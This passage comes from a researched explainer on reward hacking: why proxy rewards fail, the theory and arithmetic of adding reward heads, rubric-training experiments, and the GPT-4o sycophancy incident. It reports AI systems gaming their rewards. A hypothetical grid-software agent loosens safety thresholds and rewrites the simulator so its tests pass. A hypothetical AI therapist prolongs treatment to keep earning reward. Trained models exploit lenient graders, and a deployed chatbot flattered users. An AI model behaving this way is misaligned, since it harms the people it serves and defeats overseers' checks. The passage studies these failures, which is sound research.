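With a finite set of policies, the result reverses. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. A tie does not count as hacking. The proof shows only that such a proxy exists, so the one the designer has chosen may still be hackable.

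Skalse and colleagues call their definition of unhackability "arguably too strict". A reward can fail it because of any behaviour with a low proxy score and high true utility, even one that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable just because the robot could in principle solve climate change instead. Language models choose their words from probabilities, so designers should not expect these models' rewards to meet the definition.

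### More capable optimisers

Pan and colleagues tested in 2022 whether stronger optimisation makes the harm more likely. They defined optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and varied it mainly by changing the size of the neural network. They tested nine faulty rewards across four simulated environments (traffic, a pandemic, Riverraid and blood glucose). Five of the nine led to lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively.

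Leaving political cost out of the reward in the pandemic task produced one of the sudden drops. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions early, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy did well on health and the economy. But it imposed strict rules when the public could see little reason for them, which the researchers counted as a political cost.

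In the blood glucose task, the true reward declined gradually. The proxy measured medical risk and left out money. Larger networks reduced the risk further by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than they saved by preventing emergency visits, at about $1,350 each. Whether this was harm depends on the choice of true reward, which here was the expected cost to a patient with little money. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's treatment.

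Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the simulated car could control its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. With more testing for infection in the pandemic simulation, the proxy reward also stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. An omitted attribute can therefore suffer even when the system gains nothing by sacrificing it, because policies that treat it well and policies that treat it badly can earn the same proxy reward.

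A positive correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent harm either. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each trained policy, and in most cases it was still strongly positive after the true reward had fallen. The correlation compares runs of a single policy, so it can stay high while every run gets worse. However, reward hacking did not occur when the two rewards were very highly correlated.

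The sudden drops are difficult to predict from smaller networks. The researchers tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of their three detectors did at best slightly better than chance on at least one task. The networks were small by current standards (the trusted pandemic policy had two layers of 16 units), and the researchers had deliberately built in the faults. *Correlated Proxies* later found harm again in three of the same simulators, but it did not vary the agents' capability. Its glucose task also roughly reversed the roles of cost and health.

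A recent theoretical paper adds a condition about information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must reveal about people's preferences for a highly capable agent to optimise it safely. They treat any result below a chosen threshold V as catastrophic. Their proxy may be faulty in any way, including by omission. They prove that it needs at least

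(1/p) × D(V ‖ q)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, taken for the most attainable outcome. The number q is close to zero if agents that optimise arbitrary goals almost always produce worthless results. D measures how different two biased coins are when one lands heads with probability V and the other with probability q.

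If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent maintaining a company's software could require millions or billions of terabytes. Nobody has measured the quantities needed to decide between these figures.

The proof also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether an agent can attain it, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, so disliking one broken vase can imply disliking the next, but it still treats the groups as unrelated to each other.

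In this model, harm comes from the agent's competence, whereas a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over. Marklund and colleagues also prove that however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it weakly enough. The result requires only that some policies that look equally good beforehand are in fact better than others.

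## What one more reward head changes in theory

A small calculation shows how much a designer gains by adding reward heads one at a time. Take four attributes that people value equally, so that true utility is their sum. They share a resource, and each extra unit of an attribute uses twice as much of it as the unit before. A state is possible only if

2ᵃ + 2ᵇ + 2ᶜ + 2ᵈ ≤ 80.

All four attributes start at 3, for a total of 12, which uses 32 of the 80 units of resource. The proxy is the sum of the J attributes that have heads. According to the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a system that settles at the proxy's maximum leaves every other attribute at its floor. If that floor is f, the listed attributes share whatever resource remains, and they do so equally because that makes their sum as large as possible. Each listed attribute therefore ends at

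log₂[(80 − (4 − J) × 2ᶠ) / J].

With two heads and floors at 0, for example, each missing attribute uses one unit of resource. That leaves 39 units for each listed attribute, which brings each one to 5.3 and the total to 10.6. The table gives the final totals for three floors, along with the highest total reached on the way, assuming that the system uses up the spare resource before taking any from the missing attributes.

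| Heads | Highest total on the way | Final total, floors at 0 | Final total, floors at −10 | Final total, floors at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 6.3 | −23.7 | −293.7 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 10.6 | −9.4 | −189.4 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 14.2 | 4.2 | −85.8 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Each head recovers some value, but the worst remaining loss depends on how low the attributes still missing can fall. With three heads, the final total is roughly 14.2 plus the floor of the fourth attribute. If that floor is below about −2.2, people end up worse off than at the start. The three listed attributes cannot improve enough to make up for a floor of −100.

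It also matters which attributes have heads. Suppose that three of the attributes cannot fall below 0 but the fourth can fall to −100. Heads on those three lead to a total of −85.8, while a single head on the fourth leads to 6.3. A designer who starts with the attributes that are easiest to measure could therefore add several heads without removing most of the danger.

If the system stopped at the best moment, going from one head to four would add only 2.5 points. At the end of optimisation, with floors at −100, the three extra heads add 311 points. In this model, extra heads mainly protect against optimisation that goes too far.

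### Effects on the attributes still missing

A new head can protect more than its own attribute. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the example of effort spent on reasoning, which can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. A head for accuracy then indirectly rewards coherence too. If the same work produces the third and fourth attributes, so that the fourth always stays one unit below the third, three heads now bring the total to 16.8. This holds even if the fourth attribute's floor is −100, because the system cannot raise the third without raising the fourth.

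This protection lasts only as long as the system cannot produce one attribute without the other. Accurate answers may have been coherent in the past because careful people wrote them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures it will guide, though it adds that not every proxy becomes harmful. For a new head, the useful test is whether the system could raise the head's score while lowering an attribute the reward omits, though past data may contain no example of this.

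A new head can also put more pressure on the attributes that are still missing. Wang and Huang's model shows this even for an agent that partly shares the designer's aims. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward determines its behaviour, and the designer's true aims determine the rest. If quality i has a true weight of wᵢ and a reward weight of rᵢ, the agent behaves as if its weight were

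λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the reward covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered quality than the designer would want, and usually puts in less. Suppose, for example, that four qualities each have a true weight of 1, those with heads each have a reward weight of 1, λ = ½, and there are 100 units of effort. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it.

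| Heads | Effort on each listed quality | Effort on each missing quality | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 14 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 31 | 8 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 25 | none missing | 20.0 |

The agent still gives the missing qualities some weight, so the effort they receive never falls to zero. Each new head raises the total but reduces the effort that goes to the qualities still missing. If the fourth quality were a safety check that failed with less than 9 units of effort, adding the third head would cause it to fail, and the simple sum in the last column would not show the failure.

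Effort on a listed quality depends on how its reward weight compares with the other qualities' weights. Wang and Huang also state that a listed quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight, but the same example contradicts this. With one head, cutting that head's reward weight from 1 to 0.9 makes it too low, yet the listed quality still gets about 55 units of effort, when 25 would be ideal, because the missing qualities' weights are even lower.

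Adding a head can restart a competition for resource that had stopped. In the example of four attributes with floors at 0, if the first head gives no reward for going above 5, the system reaches 5 using spare resource and gains nothing by changing the other three, so the total is 14. If the designer adds a second head without such a limit, the system pushes the two attributes that still have no head to 0, and the total drops to 10.5. If the second head also stops at 5, the total rises to 16 and the system uses exactly 80 units of resource. That leaves no spare resource for a third head with the same limit, so to raise the third attribute, the system pushes the fourth to 0 and takes resource from the first two, which fall from 5 to 4.7. The total drops to 14.2.

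The list of attributes may also grow faster than the list of heads. Wang and Huang consider an agent with T tools, such as a web browser and a program that sends email. They assume that each tool brings at least one quality to evaluate, and that some pairs of tools bring another, such as whether the agent puts the right search result into an email. If a fraction α of the pairs interact, there are at least

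T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 20 tools bring 210. A designer who adds two heads for every tool would cover 36% of them in the first case and 19% in the second. These percentages do not measure danger, however, because many of the missing qualities may be trivial or may never compete with the listed ones.

A single overall score can depend on every attribute, though Wang and Huang reject it as a solution to this problem because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. In the calculation with four heads, the system receives only the sum, which leads it to the best possible state. A real overall score may well miss some attributes, but not because it is a single number.

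### A head is also a proxy

So far, each head has been assumed to measure its attribute perfectly. In practice, an honesty head learns from people's ratings, and raters can judge only what they notice. They may see that an answer admits doubt, cites a source and contradicts nothing they know, but they are less likely to notice that it leaves out a fact that would have changed the reader's mind. The head then rewards some signs of honesty and omits others, so the original problem recurs within the head. The everyday proxies that Neth lists, such as test scores, have the same weakness.

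The four-attribute calculation can include such a head if the fourth attribute is split into a part that its head measures and a part that it misses, with each part using the resource in the same way as the other attributes. If the system had an accurate score for all five components, each would reach 4, for a total of 20. If the hidden part falls to −10 instead, the total is 7.3, but the designer still sees a high score from the head for each of the four attributes.

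Adding a head for a value the reward leaves out may still leave a smaller part of that value out. If each remainder is less important than the last and has less room to fall, the designer can eventually ignore it. A remainder that looks minor but can fall very far would still be dangerous.

A second measure can fail in a different way from the first. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The simulation tests should detect this, so the agent changes the simulator.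 Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any single failure once it is identified, but they think the difficulty is that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Checking a head against people's judgements does not guarantee that it is safe to optimise. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and therefore four possible states. People assign 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two ways of turning only one, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. An agent's values could match people's on the first three states but assign 1.0 to the crash. The agent would then agree with people in 75% of cases, but optimising its values would lead it to cause the crash.

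The problem remains when there are more states. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that can vary continuously, some value function always nearly matches people's values almost everywhere but reaches its maximum at the worst state. This holds however small a disagreement the designer tolerates and however rare larger disagreements must be. The proof adds a spike at the worst state, so narrow that random checks nearly always miss it. Cross and colleagues do not consider such a function natural or claim that training would produce one.

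### Means listed as ends

Designers often list things, such as keeping a simulated car in the centre of its lane, that they want only as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that an agent may then pursue the means and abandon the end, even though the end is still on the list.

Their example has three states. An agent in the "common" state earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it enters the "instrumental" state, which it must pass through to reach the "terminal" state. It loses 1 point for each unit of time it spends in the instrumental state, and it can stay there or move on to the terminal state, where it earns M points and then returns to the common state.

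Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1%. An agent that always tries to move on waits about 100 steps, loses 1 point and then earns 20. That is 19 points every 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer changes the reward for the instrumental state from −1 to +1 to encourage progress. The cycle now earns 21 points every 102 steps, or 0.21 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 1 point at every step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible in this world, even though the proxy reward for reaching the goal is still 20 points. Any reward above about 0.2 for the instrumental state, or 1% of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

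Marklund and colleagues define the mistake using a state's value, V*, which measures how much reward the best policy can expect to collect from that state onwards, relative to its long-run average. A proxy confuses means with ends to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × V*.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small β leads to the worst possible behaviour if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The proof covers only the three-state world, but they expect similar trouble elsewhere when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some easily revisited states lead to good outcomes but are themselves worse than average.

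In a 2018 experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent learned from a reward model. To finish the level, it had to use a ladder to get a key, and finishing ended the game. The reward model gave points for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there.

Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment might begin by asking a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then gradually lengthen the time. A system rewarded for each short success could repeat that exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming and provide no further reward. The company could correct this once it noticed, but the system might then start repeating another intermediate step, which would need its own correction.

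Learning the reward from people's choices does not avoid the problem. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health. An assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with future rewards in mind, a standard method of learning from comparisons will learn V* instead of the true reward, given enough data. In the three-state world with ε at 1%, an agent trained on this learned reward gets stuck whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01 points.

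Rewarding the means to a goal can sometimes help. The thirst penalty helped Singh and colleagues' simulated animals, although the researchers had chosen its size by measuring fitness. Marklund and colleagues also cite a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues that adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. The agent gains points for moving closer to the goal and loses them if it moves away, so waiting at an intermediate step earns nothing extra.

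### A complete list with the wrong weights

Even if the list is complete, each head measures its attribute perfectly and no listed attribute is merely a means, the proxy can still trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. This makes it a tradeoff proxy. In the example from Cross and colleagues, people value 2a + b and the system optimises a + 2b. How much people lose depends on which combinations of a and b are possible. If a + b can be at most 10 and neither can be negative, the system chooses 10 units of b and none of a, and people get 10 points out of a possible 20. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, the system chooses about 4.5 units of a and 8.9 of b, and people get about 17.9 points out of a possible 22.4.

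Cross and colleagues' Theorem 6.1 identifies the worst that can happen in general. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if, as the system's optimising power grows without limit, the average true utility ends up at η or below, however the system optimises. They call a state "optimising" if no attribute can rise without another falling. If the set of possible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if at least one optimising state has a true utility of η or less.

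One direction of the proof is short. A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute, so a state where one attribute could rise without lowering the others cannot have the highest score. Any highest-scoring state must therefore be an optimising state. If all optimising states are worth more than η, no tradeoff proxy can be η-catastrophic.

For the other direction, Cross and colleagues choose an optimising state worth η or less and construct a proxy that scores it above every other possible state. No possible state has at least as much of every attribute as the chosen one and more of at least one. They can therefore draw a surface that touches the set of possible states only at the chosen state. The proxy rises with every attribute and is constant on this surface. Every other possible state lies below the surface, so it scores less.

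According to the theorem, the worst optimising state for the four attributes has one attribute at its maximum and the other three at their floors. The system ended up in this same state with a single head, with a value of 6.3 when the floors were 0 and −293.7 when they were −100. So if the designer knows nothing about the tradeoffs, a complete list of attributes gives no better guarantee than a list of one.

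But a weighted sum reaches that state only if its weights are very wrong. The proxy would have to weight one attribute at least 77 times as heavily as each of the others with floors at 0, and about 82,000 times as heavily with floors at −10. If the proxy gives one attribute a tenth of its proper weight and gets the others right, the total is 15.4, close to the best possible 17.3. Leaving the same attribute out would give 14.2, 4.2 or −85.8, depending on its floor. In this world, a roughly weighted head is much better than no head. The theorem allows worse cases because a tradeoff proxy does not have to be a weighted sum, and its exchange rates may change sharply from one state to another.

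The theorem also explains how Cross and colleagues' restaurant agent can give up customer satisfaction entirely. Every efficient way of spending the budget is an optimising state, including the one that produces the most meals and no satisfaction, so some tradeoff proxy leads to that state.

A tradeoff proxy can drive true utility to its lowest possible level only under a stricter condition. There must be a possible state that neither dominates another nor is dominated by one, where a state dominates another if it is better in some attributes and at least equal in the rest. Cross and colleagues describe this as possible but not very natural. If each attribute instead had its own budget, one state would have the highest value of every attribute, and every tradeoff proxy would lead to it.

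Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely. To estimate the probability, they would need to know how often training produces each possible value function. Machine learning appears to favour simple functions, so one could assume that functions with shorter descriptions are more likely. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small.

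## What happened when reward heads and criteria were added

In theory, adding a measure can reduce a loss, leave it unchanged or shift it to another attribute. Experiments are needed to show which happens in practice, and rubrics are a useful test because they add many criteria at once. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, with an average of about 26 criteria in a sample of 500 prompts. A second language model, the grader, scored responses against these criteria.

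### Separating grading errors from gaps in the rubric

A rubric reward can fail through bad measurement, when the grader credits an answer for criteria it does not meet, or through omission, when an answer has faults that no criterion covers.

To find grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers again with the same rubrics at each stage of training. To find gaps in the rubric, they had the same models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

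They trained with two graders in each subject. The cheap one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums cover all criteria, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the grader credits a criterion that it did not credit at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The rate probably understates the errors, because it leaves out any criterion that even one panel member accepts.

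With the weaker grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. With the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Versions of the trained model with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker grader at about the same rate as the 7-billion version.

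Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the cheap one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related claim in place of the required one. Better grading greatly reduced this form of hacking but did not eliminate it.

Because a panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write the same answers unaided. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop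 training. But it only tracks progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric, and cannot show whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

The strongest evidence of a gap in the rubric comes from the medical run with the stronger grader. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Both sets of judges had a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the judges with the rubric favoured the trained model while those without it favoured the original.

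The judges without the rubric also rated answers from 1 to 7. Their average ratings for the study's own prompts and for HealthBench were:

| Quality | Own prompts, original | Own prompts, trained | HealthBench, original | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
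| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the study's own prompts, only completeness improved. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. "Presence" criteria, which ask for a fact, a disclaimer or a feature of style, carry 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require correctness or forbid something carry 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead or ramble, so some developers revise their rubrics during training. During the study's training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and prohibition criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

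A model can also meet more of the criteria for an attribute without improving on the attribute itself. The model met 25.6% of the criteria for safety disclaimers before training and 60.4% afterwards, the largest gain in any category, yet its safety rating fell slightly. Advising the reader to see a doctor satisfies such a criterion even if the rest of the answer is unsafe.

The list included criteria for factual correctness, such as one requiring "no medically incorrect statements", which together carried 3.6% of the weight. The model met them slightly more often after training (39.1%, up from 36.2%), but the judges' correctness rating fell. Low weight and poor measurement together seem to explain the drop. The loss of conciseness is closer to a true omission, because a long, heavily formatted answer could satisfy the style criteria.

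Better grading reduced the damage here too. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weaker grader and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weaker grader and 0.31 with the stronger one. Even in the science run with the stronger grader, a judge without the rubric preferred the trained model's answer only 37.6% of the time.

### Are judges without a rubric a fair standard?

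These judges also worked from a list of criteria. Their instructions named the five qualities in the table and required them to rate a short, accurate answer above one that lists many items and gets several wrong. Training on the rubrics had pushed the model towards long lists, so the instructions made an unfavourable verdict on it more likely.

The correctness scale also counts errors without adjusting for answer length. An answer with one or two minor errors gets 5 points, and one with three or four gets 3. If a tenth of all claims are wrong, a 10-claim answer contains one error and gets 5, while a 30-claim answer contains three and gets 3, even though its claims are just as reliable. This may explain part of the drop. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect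 claims, but not a higher share of incorrect claims. A patient might still be worse off with the longer answer, since any of the three errors could do harm.

The judges were language models, and the researchers checked them against human experts only on how they marked individual criteria. Nobody checked whether doctors would also have preferred the original model's answers. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so another run might give different figures.

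The losses were smaller on HealthBench, where the two sets of judges split in the same way on 33% of prompts with a clear result, compared with 70% of such prompts in the study's own set. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of the weight to correctness and prohibitions. That balance cannot explain the ratings in the table, because the judges who gave them never saw a rubric. A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew only 1.7 times longer.

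*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a separate check, in which another small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on medical rubrics and tested on physician-written criteria that played no part in training. These criteria concern whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. The model's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Length was not the main cause, since a version trained to write answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria. Stopping training early would not have prevented most of the decline either, since in a repeat of the training the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

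Two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In science, one judge preferred it in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that training on medical rubrics made answers worse, but the size of the loss depends on the judge, and the result does not hold in every subject.

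The two studies disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues blame failures that the rubrics do not mention, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the criteria, which lets a model offset a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. When the second study's researchers kept the wording of the criteria but credited only groups of criteria that the answer met in full, the score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0. They then tried rewritten groups, each with a "failure clause" that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The score was 36.8 with the clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

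Summing therefore accounts for part of the loss. The researchers attribute the rest to the groups still being added together. But when they merged all the groups into one, which left nothing to add, the score was only 36.9, far below the untrained model's 54.1. Something other than summing must cause the remaining loss, and missing criteria are a plausible cause.

### Giving length its own head

An older method dealt with padded answers by using an extra head to remove something from the reward. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference from them. The reward model in *ODIN* (2024) has a quality head Q and a length head L, and together they have to explain which of two answers people chose:

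P(A preferred to B) = σ(Q(A) + L(A) − Q(B) − L(B)).

Training also minimises

|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length),

where corr is the correlation across a batch of answers. If Q has a correlation of 0.4 with length and L has one of 0.7, this comes to −0.3. The best possible value is −1, when L follows length perfectly and Q is unrelated to it. The developers then discard L and train the language model on Q alone.

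They compared models at equal answer lengths so that a judge's preference for long answers could not decide the result. Models trained on Q did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each token also helped, but less. Keeping the language model close to its original behaviour also limited length, but made the answers worse.

For length, the added head reduced the harm. But this worked because the developers already knew that length was distorting the reward, and a computer can count tokens exactly. A preference for confident or flattering answers would be much harder to measure and remove. Discarding a head also cannot add an attribute that raters overlooked. Zhang and colleagues saw the method fail on unfamiliar prompts and concluded that correcting for length alone was not enough.

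### Attribute heads and an overall score

Zhang and colleagues combined an overall score, learned from people's choices between answers, with heads for HelpSteer2's five attributes. They expected this to be harder to exploit, because an answer would have to do well on several attributes at once. They started with two separate reward models, one for the overall score and one for the attributes, and averaged their results. During reinforcement learning, the gold score rose steadily. But when they generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest average, these answers were worse than those chosen by an overall score alone.

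The attribute model had much less high-quality data than the overall model because careful ratings on several attributes are expensive, and its mistakes made the average worse. Adding a head for an important attribute can therefore do harm if the head measures that attribute badly.

Training both parts on top of one shared network solved much of this problem. The loss is the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss for the overall head and the squared error for the attribute heads, so both kinds of data shape the features all the heads use. People's choices improve the attribute scores, and the attribute ratings help the overall head distinguish good answers from merely plausible ones.

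The combined model resisted hacking about equally well when the researchers scored answers with only the overall head. Training the reward model with the attribute heads had already made it harder to hack, so the language model did not need to optimise the attribute scores.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If overall and attribute ratings tend to rise together, and some technical conditions hold, there are constants c and ε such that

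average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε.

With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, an answer with an overall score of 4 has an average attribute score of at least 1. But five attributes with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −7 average 1, so the theorem does not rule out one attribute collapsing. It also does not cover attributes that have no head. The experiment shows that attribute heads can reduce errors in an overall score, but it does not show what happens to qualities that neither the attribute heads nor the gold model measures.

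### A second reward for images

Some omissions are easy to see in generated images. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained models that turn random noise into a picture step by step. One of their rewards, GenEval, checks only whether a picture contains the objects the prompt asked for, in the right arrangement. Models trained on GenEval alone drew the right objects but often simplified the scene or left out the background.

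Liang and colleagues then added HPS, a reward model trained on people's preferences between images. The models kept the requested objects and produced richer, more natural scenes. The researchers report that the second reward delayed hacking and made it less severe, but that the shortcuts could still take over if training went on long enough, so they recommend stopping early. The evidence consists of example pictures, without a count of missing backgrounds or a measurement of when hacking began, so the length of the delay is unknown.

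HPS also has weaknesses, as models trained only on human-preference rewards tended to repeat a few styles and colours. Used together, each reward seems to have limited the shortcuts that the other allowed. Penalising departures from the original model helped less. It slowed the rise in reward, but pictures at the same reward level had similar faults.

Adding rewards also made some results worse. In the larger of the two models, the GenEval score was 0.976 after training on GenEval alone and 0.924 after training on GenEval, HPS and a measure of how well the picture matches the text. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved only 22.0% of problems within four attempts when they added a brevity reward to the correctness reward, compared with 58.1% when they rewarded brevity only for correct answers.

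### Several judges of the same quality

A developer can also add measures by having several models score the same output and averaging the results. Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles of reward models were harder to exploit than a single model. The benefit was larger when the models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training. (Pretraining is the stage at which a model first learns from large amounts of text.) Some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the models made similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments by Coste and co-authors with similar results.

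A standard formula shows why more members cannot solve this problem. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of n judges is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With a correlation of 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to 62.5% of its original value, but no number of judges can reduce it below 50%. An optimiser can keep exploiting the part the judges share.

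Disagreement between judges does not reveal their shared error either, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* emphasises. If two judges both rate an answer 2 points too high, they agree perfectly, but their average is 2 points too high. If one of them instead rates it 2 points too low, they disagree by 4 points even though their average is correct.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit when a language model learned mathematics from evaluators' judgements of its solutions, without access to the correct answers. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one. In both cases, though, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell late in training while the evaluators' reward kept rising.

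Ensembles reduce errors that their members do not share. They do little to protect an omitted attribute, because models that all learned from ratings that left it out will all tend to miss it. The three-model panel in the rubric study has the same limitation. The panel agreed that the trained answers were worse, but its models may share a bias against long answers.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered its users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A new reward signal contributed to this behaviour.

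OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

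Adding a reward signal can change which reply scores highest even when the primary signal is kept. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward and the primary signal the rest, the candid reply wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If user ratings make up 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64, because the primary signal still scores the candid reply higher but no longer has enough weight to decide the result.

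OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, even though its written guidelines for the model discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in the trial liked it.

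The rollout finished on 25 April. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company also promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the metrics look good.

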